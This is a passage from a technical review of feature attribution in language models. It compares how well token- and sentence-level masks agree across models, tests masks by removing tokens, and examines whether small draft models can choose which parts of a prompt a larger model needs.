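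Rai and colleagues tested only classification because models write different texts in open-ended tasks, which leaves no shared output to explain. This problem appears in the comparison by Shilpika and colleagues, who applied their probabilistic score to seven prompts and eight models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model's scores explained its own response. Asked what year Albert Einstein visited Mars, most of the models shown answered incorrectly, and GPT-Neo produced only blank spaces when it always chose the most likely next token. Two models' masks for this prompt may therefore explain different outputs, such as a false date and blank spaces.

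The comparison is qualitative because it uses heatmaps and does not measure agreement. The clearest pattern is in words that mark a prompt's format. In a prompt with the labels "Sentence" and "Question", both labels generally scored high across the models, but "Sentence" scored lower in GPT-Neo, whose tokenizer splits it into two tokens. In another prompt, all the tokenizers shown split "Passage", which scored lower than the unsplit "Question".

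This fits the low scores that the formula predicts for split words, but other differences could also explain it. GPT-Neo is older than most of the other models and generated a different response, and "Passage" and "Question" have different functions in the prompt. Comparing the same word, split and unsplit, in the same model would isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

Changing part of a word can change a model's answer. In one experiment, a small Llama model gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with "Passage". Shilpika and colleagues replaced only the second token of that word, "age", with "entence", so that the label read "Passentence". The model then gave the same coherent answer as it did with the label "Sentence". A model whose tokenizer keeps "Passage" whole has no matching token for an attribution method to credit.

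Studies that measure agreement on models' own responses find that it is low. When Rauba and colleagues compared seven models with their word-replacement method, the Spearman correlations of the word scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by their impact on each model and found correlations close to zero between most models, such as 0.12 between Phi-3 and Llama-3-70B. The exception was 0.44 between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini. The second study ranks a list of adjectives rather than the positions in one prompt, so it tests whether some words have a strong effect in general. It found no sign of a list of adjectives that would strongly affect all models.

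### When models explain the same response

Giving models the same answer removes one source of disagreement between their attributions. In *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that pairs each question with several Wikipedia paragraphs, many of them irrelevant. They then fed the same answers to smaller Llama models and used every model to compute a leave-one-out score for each sentence in the paragraphs.

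The 8B model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the 70B model's, and the 1B model's scores had a correlation of 0.88. These correlations, which look far higher than those for Llama-2, can come almost entirely from a few very influential sentences. In a typical HotpotQA example, only a few of the 41 sentences affect the answer much.

Suppose two of the 41 sentences score 5 and 4 in the large model and 4 and 5 in the small one. The other 39 scores vary randomly around zero in each model, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and no relation between the models. The expected results are:

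| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top 3 | 0.51 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.14 |

For each sentence, the Pearson correlation multiplies the score's deviation from the average in one model by its deviation in the other, then adds up these products. The two influential sentences contribute about 20 each, while a typical sentence with small scores contributes about 0.04. The correlation can therefore reach 0.94 even if the models disagree about the order of the top two sentences and about all the others. The Spearman correlation depends almost entirely on the other 39 sentences.

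A high Pearson correlation is still meaningful for finding the main evidence for an answer. Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to identify the sentences with unusually high scores in the 70B model, and 85% of these were among the 8B model's top ten sentences. Ten random sentences out of 41 would include only about 24%, so the small model is a good substitute for this purpose. The results were somewhat worse when they used Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B to stand in for the Llama model, so part of the agreement depends on the models being related.

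In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models with a similar method and found less agreement. They gave eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, each with a passage of text. For every model, they measured the same output, the log-odds of one answer over the other. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed.

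In Chlenski and colleagues' study, the median correlation between two models' sentence scores was 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, 0.75 between Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, and only 0.18 for the least similar pair. The study reports squared correlations, so these figures are their square roots, for comparison with those from *AttriBoT*.

The models' answers correlated more strongly, with a median of 0.85. Chlenski and colleagues summarise this as models agreeing on the answer but often disagreeing on the reason. They also show that part of the difference comes from the mix of questions. If two models answer most questions correctly, their log-odds fall into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and this split alone produces a high correlation. The correlation between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o was 0.81 overall, but 0.65 and 0.59 within the two groups. Among questions that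 both models answer correctly, sentence scores can agree better than confidence does.

Noise explains little of the disagreement between models, whose scores typically have a correlation of 0.67. Two runs of GPT-4o agreed more closely, giving sentence scores with a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a Spearman correlation of 0.87. The Spearman correlation is lower because sentences that hardly matter change order from run to run.

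### Which differences explain the gap?

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Output explained | Unit | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues | Same label, two seeds | Token | Jaccard, top 25% | 0.56–0.68 |
| Rai and colleagues, LIME | Label, separate fine-tuning | Word | Jaccard, top 3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Rai and colleagues, SHAP | Label, separate fine-tuning | Word | Jaccard, top 3 | 0.26–0.57 |
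| Rauba and colleagues | Each model's own answers | Word | Spearman | −0.07–0.44 |
| Chlenski and colleagues | Same yes-or-no answer | Sentence | Pearson | 0.67 (median) |
| Liu and colleagues, *AttriBoT* | Same written response | Sentence | Pearson | 0.88–0.94 |

Scoring whole sentences hides disagreement about the words inside them. If one model relies on "superb" and another on "moving" in "The acting was superb and the story moving", their word masks differ but their sentence masks match. Scoring by sentence probably raises the figures in the last two rows. It cannot explain the difference between those rows, since both studies removed sentences.

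The invented example with 41 sentences shows that a Pearson correlation of 0.94 can occur with a top-3 overlap of about 0.5. The choice of measure could therefore explain most of the gap between *AttriBoT* and the higher SHAP figures for Llama-2. But it cannot fully explain the LIME figures, because if two Llama-2 models shared two dominant words on most inputs and LIME found them, the average overlap would be well above 0.2.

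Rai and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately, and Zafar and colleagues found that retraining even the last few layers changes the mask. Separate fine-tuning may therefore have added differences that the original Llama-2 models did not have. Free responses add further differences, because Nguyen obtained different maps for different outputs even from a single model. But models that give the same output do not always agree closely on the mask, as the median of 0.67 on BoolQ shows.

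LIME samples random deletions, and Rauba and colleagues sampled the answers, so sampling noise lowers the agreement in both studies by an unknown amount. Leave-one-out scores for a fixed response involve no sampling and vary little between runs. The lowest figures in the table come from the noisiest methods, but this pattern alone does not show that noise caused them.

**The task.** None of these four differences explains why Qwen 7B and 14B correlate at only 0.75 on BoolQ while Llama 8B and 70B reach 0.94 on HotpotQA, because each pair comes from one model family and both studies removed sentences, fixed the output and used Pearson correlations. A likely reason is that the evidence is more concentrated in HotpotQA. The answer there is often a name or date that appears in one or two of 41 sentences, and any competent model needs those sentences to predict it. BoolQ prompts had only about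 eight segments each, and a yes-or-no judgement can draw on several of them or on what the model already knows. This is an inference, because neither study varied the task while keeping the models and scores the same.

The evidence suggests that related models usually rely on the same main passage when a prompt has one, but often differ in which words within it matter most. A developer could reasonably use a small model to locate the source of a quoted fact, but it would be a poor way to tell whether a larger model depends on an applicant's name.

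### Why one answer can differ more than a whole text

The removals by Chlenski and colleagues help to explain why agreement falls when the question narrows to one answer. Removing a sentence changes the list of numbers from which the model computes its next word. Let Δz be that change, and let v be the direction that separates "yes" from "no". The change in the log-odds is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

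The first factor is the size of the change. The second, the length of v, is fixed for each model and task. The third, the cosine, measures how well the change lines up with the answer. For example, if removing a sentence produces a change of size 10 in two models, and v has length 1 in both, a cosine of 0.30 in the first model gives an effect of 3, which is six times the effect of 0.5 given by a cosine of 0.05 in the second.

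Chlenski and colleagues compared each quantity between pairs of open models. The table again gives square roots of their median figures.

| Quantity compared for each sentence | Correlation between two models |
|---|---|
| Average attention received | 0.95 |
| Size of the change when removed, ‖Δz‖ | 0.92 |
| Effect on the answer, Δℓ | 0.63 |
| Alignment with the answer, cos(Δz, v) | 0.45 |

The last three rows come from the same removals, so a difference in method cannot explain the gap between them. Models agree on how much a sentence matters in general but disagree on what it contributes to this particular answer. Some of the agreement in the first two rows may come from sentence length, because a long sentence is likely to receive more attention and cause a larger change in any model.

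One model's average attention to a sentence typically explained less than 1% of the variation in how much removing that sentence changed another model's answer. The high agreement that Maiorca and colleagues found for attention over whole documents therefore does not imply that models rely on the same text for a given answer.

Averaging is probably a second cause. Marginal influence covers all later positions, so differences that affect only some of them partly cancel out, much as individual models' deviations do in a consensus. Suppose two models' scores for a single output correlate at r, and their differences change independently from one output to the next. After averaging over T outputs, the correlation becomes

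r_T = T r / (1 + (T − 1) r)

With r = 0.2, averaging over ten outputs gives a correlation of 0.71, and averaging over 100 gives 0.96. Averaging would raise the correlation less for real models, because some of their differences persist from one output to the next. In the census, gradient lengths averaged over many positions correlated at only 0.63 between two models.

Redundancy may also contribute. Zafar and colleagues suggest that when a review contains several words of praise, two classifiers can reach the same label through different words. Each of those words also helps to predict other parts of the text, so a model that hardly uses one of them for the label may still use it for those predictions. This would make whole-text profiles more similar across models than masks for the label, but the studies did not test it.

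### An experiment that would separate the causes

Testing these explanations would require one set of models and prompts, with one condition changed at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) provides part of the design by separately varying the random seeds for model training and for the explanation method's sampling. The same procedure would work for language models, and the retrained Pythia copies could supply the training seeds. Testing larger models from several families would show whether the results extend beyond small ones.

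| Condition to change | Comparison | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Two LIME runs on one model | Overlap barely higher than between models |
| Unit | Remove words, then whole sentences | Agreement rises sharply for sentences |
| Measure | Pearson, Spearman and top-3 overlap on the same scores | Only the Pearson correlation is high |
| Response | One shared response, then each model's own | Agreement falls for models' own responses |
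| Fine-tuning | The same models before and after separate fine-tuning | Agreement falls after fine-tuning |
| Task | Evidence in one sentence, then spread over several | Agreement falls when the evidence is spread out |
| Scope of the output | Effects on one answer, then on all later positions | Agreement rises with the number of positions |

Comparisons of tasks and scope should use leave-one-out scores with a fixed response, since these have the least noise. For scope, the researcher would place the answer at the start of a longer fixed continuation, remove each word once, and record the change at every later position. Scoring the answer alone, then ten positions, then all of them would show how quickly agreement between models rises as more positions are included. If agreement followed the averaging formula, the differences between models would be mostly specific to each output, whereas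 if it levelled off early, the models would have lasting differences in which words they use.

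## Does a mask hold up when tokens are removed, in its own model and in another?

Because models can agree on an unfaithful mask, researchers also test masks by removing tokens from the prompt. They can run this test on the model that produced the mask, or on another model to see whether the mask transfers.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a mask marks a set of tokens M in a prompt P, and the model's response to the full prompt is R. The necessity test removes the marked tokens, and the sufficiency test keeps only those tokens. Each measures a fall in log-probability:

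necessity: log p(R | P) − log p(R | P without M)

sufficiency: log p(R | P) − log p(R | M)

A faithful mask should produce a large fall in the necessity test and a small one in the sufficiency test. Many studies use a simpler version that checks only whether the answer is still correct.

A mask can pass one test and fail the other. In the film review where either "superb" or "moving" is enough for the answer "positive", a mask with only "superb" passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test. A mask of the entire prompt passes both tests without showing which tokens matter. A fair test therefore fixes the number of tokens in a mask and compares it with random masks of the same size.

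Removing several tokens can also do much more damage than their separate scores suggest. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, define the deletion effect f(D) as the rise in a model's loss when a set of tokens D disappears from the prompt. The interaction between tokens i and j is then

f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j})

If removing "superb" or "moving" alone raises the loss by 0.02, and removing both raises it by 1.50, the interaction is 1.46. Raiyan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage from deleting q tokens with scores sᵢ:

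f(D) ≤ C Σ sᵢ + (γ/2) q(q − 1)

Here C converts scores into damage, and γ is the largest interaction between any two tokens. The proof assumes that a token's score limits the damage from deleting that token alone, which is close to what a faithfulness test is meant to check. The second term also grows with the number of pairs of deleted tokens, which is 4,950 for 100 tokens, so the limit is loose unless interactions are tiny.

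Both tests can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. The sufficiency test usually produces the stranger text, because it leaves only fragments. In an example from Raiyan and colleagues, keeping four tokens of "The movie was good, and I liked it very much" gives "movie good liked much". In the necessity test, removing "wonderful", "Sentiment" and the colon from the earlier film prompt leaves "The film was slow but." The prompt no longer indicates that a label should follow, so the answer "positive" becomes unlikely whether or not the model relied on "wonderful".

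Random removal is a partial control because it also breaks the text, but differently. Removing whole passages leaves more natural text but gives no information about the individual words within them.

### A known passage in irrelevant text

Researchers can test a mask more strictly when they know in advance which tokens matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid one sentence in long, unrelated prose. The sentence gave "Yin" as the password to an invented place, "Hagazin", and the prompt ended by asking for it. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they computed each token's score for "Yin".

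Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the final question. The rest of the prompt is irrelevant by design. They tested seven existing methods on Llama-2-7B, and six also on Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the hit ratios for Mistral 7B in per cent.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
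|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Contrastive single-pass score (Feng and colleagues) | 13.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to each token) | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 (weighted attention heads) | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
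| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method gave more than 94% of the total score to irrelevant text. On Llama-2 at 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did worse than giving every token the same score (1.7% against 1.9%).

With AT2, the error grew with length on this model even though the contrast between relevant and irrelevant tokens became sharper. The first row implies that about 72 tokens are relevant at every length, while the number of irrelevant tokens rises from about 930 to more than 9,900. The average relevant token scored about 3 times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and about 8 times as high at 10,000. The hit ratio still fell because many more irrelevant tokens each received a small score. If a tool adds up scores by paragraph, a long irrelevant paragraph can therefore outscore the decisive sentence.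 A top-k mask depends on the ranking, which may be much better than the hit ratio suggests.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a sufficiency test, which does depend on the ranking. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from question-answering prompts and measured accuracy. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent.

| Scores used to choose tokens | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
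| Equal scores (arbitrary choice) | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

Even gradient norms, which had nearly the lowest hit ratios, identified far more of the useful tokens than an arbitrary choice. The methods performed almost equally well with half the tokens removed, and differed only when the mask was small.

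The closest test of necessity used 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text from Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues found the prompt tokens with the highest attribution scores for toxic words and replaced them with spaces. The average toxicity of the output fell from 0.53 to 0.28 with AT2 and to 0.24 with their own method. They did not compare this with replacing random tokens, so part of the fall could come from damaging the prompt.

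### The proposed correction

Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) asks which tokens would make the answer more likely if the model paid them more attention. It adds a number αᵢ to the raw attention that token i receives, with the same number in every head and layer, before the softmax turns raw attention into weights. It then searches for the numbers that minimise

−log p(y | x, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer token, σ squeezes each number into the range 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for raising many tokens at once. The final values of α are the scores.

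The idea came from a prompt with three conflicting passwords. The model preferred the first, but adding attention to the second raised that password's probability from about 14% to about 40% and changed the answer.

ABO did best in both tests, although at 10,000 tokens it still gave about 85% of the score to irrelevant text. It needs a separate optimisation for each example, and Zhang and colleagues report that its results vary between runs. A high score shows that extra attention to a token would support the answer, but the model may not have relied on that token at its normal level of attention. In one of their cases, a model solved a maths problem incorrectly because it overlooked the word "remaining", and extra attention to that word corrected the answer.

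### Masks that share an error

Zhang and colleagues show AT2's scores for one prompt, where much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". They describe a general pattern in which methods give tokens high scores for being prominent in the attention structure, even when those tokens don't affect the answer. These tokens are equally common in every model's prompt, so masks from different models could agree because they share this error.

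A rank correlation would hardly reveal that two models disagree about the tokens that affect the answer. Suppose both models rank all the irrelevant tokens of a 10,000-token prompt in the same order, but each places the 72 relevant tokens at random. Their Spearman correlation would still be about 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare masks between models, so we don't know how much real agreement comes from shared errors. Maiorca and colleagues found agreement on attention that does not depend on punctuation, but their census had no question with a known answer, so it could not separate tokens that matter for an answer from tokens that only attract attention. A better check would be to hide the same sentence in several models' prompts and measure agreement separately on the relevant tokens and on the rest.

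### Letting a small model choose the prompt for a large one

Sufficiency across models has a commercial use. Before a model writes its first word, it has to process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, which is slow and expensive for long documents. If a small model can tell which parts a large one needs, the large one can skip the rest. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Speculative Prefill*, developed this into a method that requires no training:

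1. The small model, called the draft model, reads the full prompt and writes a few words of its own, typically eight tokens.
2. For each prompt token i, the software records the attention it receives at each of the N steps. It takes the highest value across all layers ℓ and heads h, then averages over the steps j: Iᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₗ,ₕ aᵢⱼ(ℓ, h).
3. It smooths these scores along the text, divides the prompt into chunks of neighbouring tokens and averages the scores within each chunk.
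4. It keeps the highest-scoring chunks up to a chosen share of the prompt, called the keep rate.
5. The target model receives only those chunks and writes the answer.

The words that the draft model writes in the first step reduce two known biases of attention, towards the opening tokens and towards the most recent ones. The resulting binary mask keeps or removes whole chunks, and the target model's performance tests whether the kept chunks are sufficient.

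Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to choose text for the 70B and 405B versions. The table shows the 70B model's scores on 32,000-token prompts from RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks.

| Task | Full prompt | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden facts | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Following a chain of variables | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Answering questions about passages | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Aggregation, such as finding the most common words | 96.9 | 70.0 |

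Counting words requires the whole text, so no small mask can be sufficient, whichever model produces it. The loss on aggregation is therefore not necessarily a failure of the draft model. On a chain of variables, the score also fell to 89.6 when the method kept only about 400 tokens of each 4,000-token prompt.

Galim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) compared the token scores themselves in *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs*. In a small test with two Qwen2.5 models, the scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model correlated strongly with those from the 14-billion-parameter target, and larger drafts matched the target better. They also proved that, in a single attention layer and under certain conditions on its inputs, similar outputs imply similar attention weights. This result does not automatically extend to a draft and a target with different numbers of layers.

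A comparison of ways to shorten prompts suggests that a general ranking of a document's tokens is a poor substitute for one that takes the question into account. A Llama 70B model scored 50.0 on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, with full prompts. It scored 48.4 with about 1,000 tokens chosen by speculative prefill, and 33.6 with the same number chosen by LLMLingua-2, a trained model that scores tokens without considering the question. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as whether they keep neighbouring tokens together, so the use of the question may not explain the whole gap.

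### Draft models from another family

The draft and target models in these tests came from the same family and shared a tokenizer, which could explain their agreement. In *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill*, Upasani, Raju and colleagues (2026) combined Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Because these models' tokenizers differ, the software converts the chosen chunks back into text, marks the gaps with a symbol and tokenizes the result again for the target model.

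This also gives the remaining tokens new, consecutive position numbers. Liu and colleagues found that keeping the original numbers was essential, especially for retrieval and counting tasks, but Upasani and colleagues report that renumbering made a negligible difference.

Upasani and colleagues tested two targets with drafts from both families, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B, at equal keep rates. They used LongBench v2, which has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents that averaged around 250,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

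| Target | Full prompt | Keep rate | Llama draft | Qwen draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 25% | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 50% | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.2 | 25% | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.2 | 50% | 30.0 | 29.4 |

The draft model from the target's own family did better in only one of the four comparisons. Upasani and colleagues conclude that attention-based scores transfer reliably between model families, and that shortened prompts largely retain 90% to 100% of full-prompt performance.

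These scores are too close to guessing to support that conclusion. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy, which would count as retaining 80% of the Llama model's performance and 86% of the Qwen model's. With 503 questions, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences in the table. The 8B models could hardly do the task even with the full document, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a draft chose the right parts.

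A model can keep the same accuracy while changing its answers. With the Qwen draft at 50%, the Llama target scored 31.2% overall, the same as with full prompts. But its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 37.8% on short documents and fell on medium and long ones, so some answers must have become correct and others incorrect. A faithfulness test would check whether the target still gave its original answers.

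In Code Debug, a model must identify which of four functions in a large program contains a deliberate error, so guessing would score 25%. The last column in this table subtracts that 25% before calculating the share of performance retained. DeepSeek models are more informative targets because they scored well above chance.

| Target and task | Draft | Keep rate | Full prompt | Shortened | Retained | Retained above guessing |
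|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, LongBench v2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 58.3 | 54.1 | 93% | 87% |
| R1, LongBench v2 | Qwen3-4B | 6% | 58.3 | 53.3 | 91% | 85% |
| R1, LongBench v2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 6% | 58.3 | 47.9 | 82% | 69% |
| R1, LongBench v2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 58.3 | 45.9 | 79% | 63% |
| R1, Code Debug | Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 74.4 | 70.3 | 95% | 92% |
| R1, Code Debug | Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 74.4 | 62.4 | 84% | 76% |
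| V3.1, Code Debug | Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 67.5 | 59.1 | 88% | 80% |

The best draft models kept most of R1's performance with only 6% of the text. At the same keep rate, the smallest draft, Qwen3-1.7B, lost almost a third of the performance above guessing, and keeping 10% of the text did not help (46.9%). Upasani and colleagues attribute the gap to context length, since Qwen3-1.7B handles 32,000 tokens and Qwen3-4B handles 262,000. But context length cannot fully explain it, because Llama 3.1 8B handles only about half as many tokens as Qwen3-4B and did slightly better. The draft's ability seems to matter more than its family, although there was no small DeepSeek draft to compare.

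They explain the losses on Code Debug by saying that an error in one function may be visible only from details elsewhere in the program that look unimportant by themselves.

The first version of LongBench provides a second set of scores well above chance, at an average keep rate of 45%. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 55.3 to 54.3 with a Qwen draft model, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 57.3 to 56.0 with a Llama draft model. The target models did retain about 98% of their performance here, but they still had nearly half of the text.

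### Would random chunks have done as well?

Upasani and colleagues did not test random chunks, so for most of their tasks it is unclear how much of the performance depended on the draft's choices. On most tasks, Liu and colleagues' method, speculative prefill, outperformed two systems that retrieve sentences by similarity to the question, which makes a purely accidental result unlikely within a model family. *Glimpse* (2026), which uses draft attention for a related purpose, gives further support. With a tenth of the text available, its target accepted 11% to 60% more correct draft tokens than with three rules based on recency or past attention. However, its draft is a one-layer network attached to the target, so the result provides little evidence about separately trained models.

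Retrieval tasks indirectly test whether a mask works across model families. Upasani and colleagues shortened RULER prompts for DeepSeek-V3 from 128,000 tokens to 16,000, using a Llama or Qwen draft model to choose what to keep. With either draft model, DeepSeek-V3 found single hidden facts every time, whereas random chunks of the same total length would include a given fact only about one time in eight. A model from one family can therefore locate the passage that a model from another family needs.

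The choice of draft mattered on harder retrieval tasks. On the hardest version of a task whose text contained many similar facts, the target scored 96.8 with the Llama draft and 76.4 with the Qwen draft. It scored just 32.2 with the full prompt, but that score is a poor reference because the researchers had to discard some of the stored information to fit the full text into memory. They did not have to do this for the shortened prompts.

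### A small model's attention as a guide to memory

In a further version of their memory experiment, Maiorca and colleagues tested transfer at a finer scale. They tested whether a model with 0.5 billion parameters could help decide which stored results a larger model should keep. The larger models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and phi-4. Each head's share of the memory stayed fixed, so the small model affected only which tokens filled it.

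The small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, read each document without the question and then repeated it. The researchers transferred its attention scores to the target's tokens through the characters they share. A linear formula, fitted on 48 documents for each target, turned them into a prediction g between 0 and 1 for each token in each head. The final score was

target's own score × (1 + 2g)

The small model could therefore raise a token's score up to threefold, but it did not replace the target model's own estimate. The RULER scores below are for prompts of about 4,000 tokens, with the memory cut to a sixteenth of its full size.

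| Target | Target's own score | With the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 72.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| phi-4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |

The three targets from other families gained 5 to 6 points, while the two Qwen targets gained almost nothing or lost points, so similarity between models of the same family cannot explain the pattern. On RULER, the small model helped in 20 of the 25 combinations of target, prompt length and memory size.

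The method did not help on LongBench, where the tasks are more realistic. In eight settings, the scores rose once, by 0.1, stayed level once and fell six times, by up to 3.4 points. Part of the gain on RULER may also come from the formula, which was fitted to imitate a more computationally demanding way of choosing what to keep. Repeating the test with the small model's scores shuffled would show how much its attention contributed. Maiorca and colleagues present the method as a probe of whether the signal transfers and do not recommend it for practical use.

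### Word-level masks from a much older kind of model

Raiyan and colleagues went further by taking masks from BERT-type encoders and by selecting individual tokens instead of chunks. These encoders have about 110 million parameters, read text in both directions and do not generate any. The encoder scores each token for the task, the software keeps the top 80%, 60% or 50% in their original order, and one of five language models answers the shortened prompt.

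The two scoring methods were GlobEnc and DecompX. GlobEnc combines attention weights with vector lengths and follows them through the layers. DecompX splits each internal representation into the contributions of the input tokens, and also covers the parts of the network outside attention.

Besides keeping the top-scoring tokens, Raiyan and colleagues ran two controls missing from most work on speculative prefill: keeping random tokens and keeping the lowest-scoring ones. Keeping the bottom 80% removes the top 20%, so this control also tests whether the top tokens are necessary. The table shows the percentage accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on film reviews and school maths problems. With full prompts, the model scored about 96% on both.

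| Tokens kept | Reviews, GlobEnc | Reviews, DecompX | Maths, GlobEnc | Maths, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 80% | 95.6 | 84.2 | 72.4 | 85.0 |
| Random 80% | 95.1 | 94.2 | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| Bottom 80% | 91.4 | 85.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Top 50% | 93.2 | 64.1 | 33.2 | 53.3 |
| Random 50% | 88.6 | 89.3 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Bottom 50% | 62.6 | 69.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On maths problems, the encoder's top tokens were clearly more necessary than random ones. Removing them cut accuracy to about 4%, compared with about 38% for random removal. But they were not sufficient, since removing even the lowest-scoring fifth of the tokens lowered accuracy by at least 11 points. A maths problem has few spare words and can't be solved if a number is missing. The mask's transfer from the encoder to o3-mini may therefore reflect what the problem requires more than any similarity in how the two models process it.

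Film reviews are more redundant, because a typical review expresses its verdict many times. Models were still almost 90% accurate when given a random half of the tokens, so high accuracy on this task is only weak evidence that a mask has found the important tokens. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the reviews and their labels during training, but redundancy is a simpler explanation.

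On the reviews, o3-mini scored 64% with the top half of tokens ranked by DecompX, well below its score with random tokens and even below its score with DecompX's bottom half. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also fell to about 63% with DecompX's top half, but Llama-3 8B scored 87% and Llama-3 70B scored 84%. A word-level mask can therefore be nearly sufficient for one model and quite inadequate for another. All five models scored between 92% and 94% with GlobEnc's top half, so the failure depends on both the scoring method and the target model.

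### From passages to single words

Speculative prefill can succeed even if the draft and target models' token scores have little in common, because it averages scores over chunks. Upasani and colleagues used chunks of 32 tokens for most tasks and 128 for code. Suppose 10% of the variation in each model's token scores comes from a component that both models share and that is the same for all tokens in a chunk. The rest is unrelated between the models and from token to token. The token scores then correlate at 0.10, but the formula for averaging over outputs also applies to tokens, and it gives a correlation of about 0.78 between the scores of 32-token chunks. The two models would therefore choose many of the same chunks. Even a perfect match between chunks would not show which words the target used, since the target receives all 32 tokens in each chunk.

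A high keep rate makes the test even easier. If the answer depends on one paragraph, thousands of different masks that keep a quarter of the text will include it. The successful transfers therefore support using one model to find the passage behind another model's answer, as *AttriBoT* does with small Llama models, and extend this use to models from different families. They give no comparable support for using one model's mask to decide which word in that passage changed another model's answer.

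Testing single words would require removing them from the target model's prompt while leaving the rest of the passage in place. A researcher could compare the effects of removing a second model's highest-ranked words, the target's own highest-ranked words, and random words of the same type. The word-level mask would have transferred if the first two removals lowered the probability of the target's original response by similar amounts and the random removal did not.

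## Which kinds of tokens carry influence in many models?

In many models, format words such as "Answer:" and the punctuation at the end of a prompt affect the output more than most content words do. These models agree about token roles, the functions that tokens have in a prompt, but they may not agree about individual tokens.

Most examples in this table come from a news-sorting prompt that Bai, Huang and colleagues used in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024).

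| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Classify the news articles" |
| Format word | "Article:", "Answer:" |
| Label (the answer to a solved example) | "Business", "Sports" |
| Content word | "Yankees", "victory" |
| Function word | "the", "with" |
| Punctuation | Full stop, comma |
| Chat-template marker | The special token that opens a user's turn |
| First token | Whichever token opens the text |

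The first token often receives a lot of attention whatever it is, although attention heads may pass on little information from it. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Some of the memory-saving methods that Maiorca and colleagues review always keep them.

Studies define token roles differently. Bai and colleagues, for example, put punctuation and function words in one category, so their results can't separate the two.

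### Same roles, different tokens

Suppose two models label the review "Superb acting, moving story." as positive. The scores are invented.

| Token | Role | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superb | Content | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| acting | Content | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| , | Punctuation | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| moving | Content | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| story | Content | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| . | Punctuation | 0.08 | 0.02 |
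| Sentiment | Format | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| : | Format | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Both models give 60% of the total score to content words, 30% to format words and 10% to punctuation. But their top-three masks have no token in common, and the Spearman correlation between their token scores is −0.71. Two models can therefore give the same share of the score to each kind of token even when their scores for individual tokens differ.

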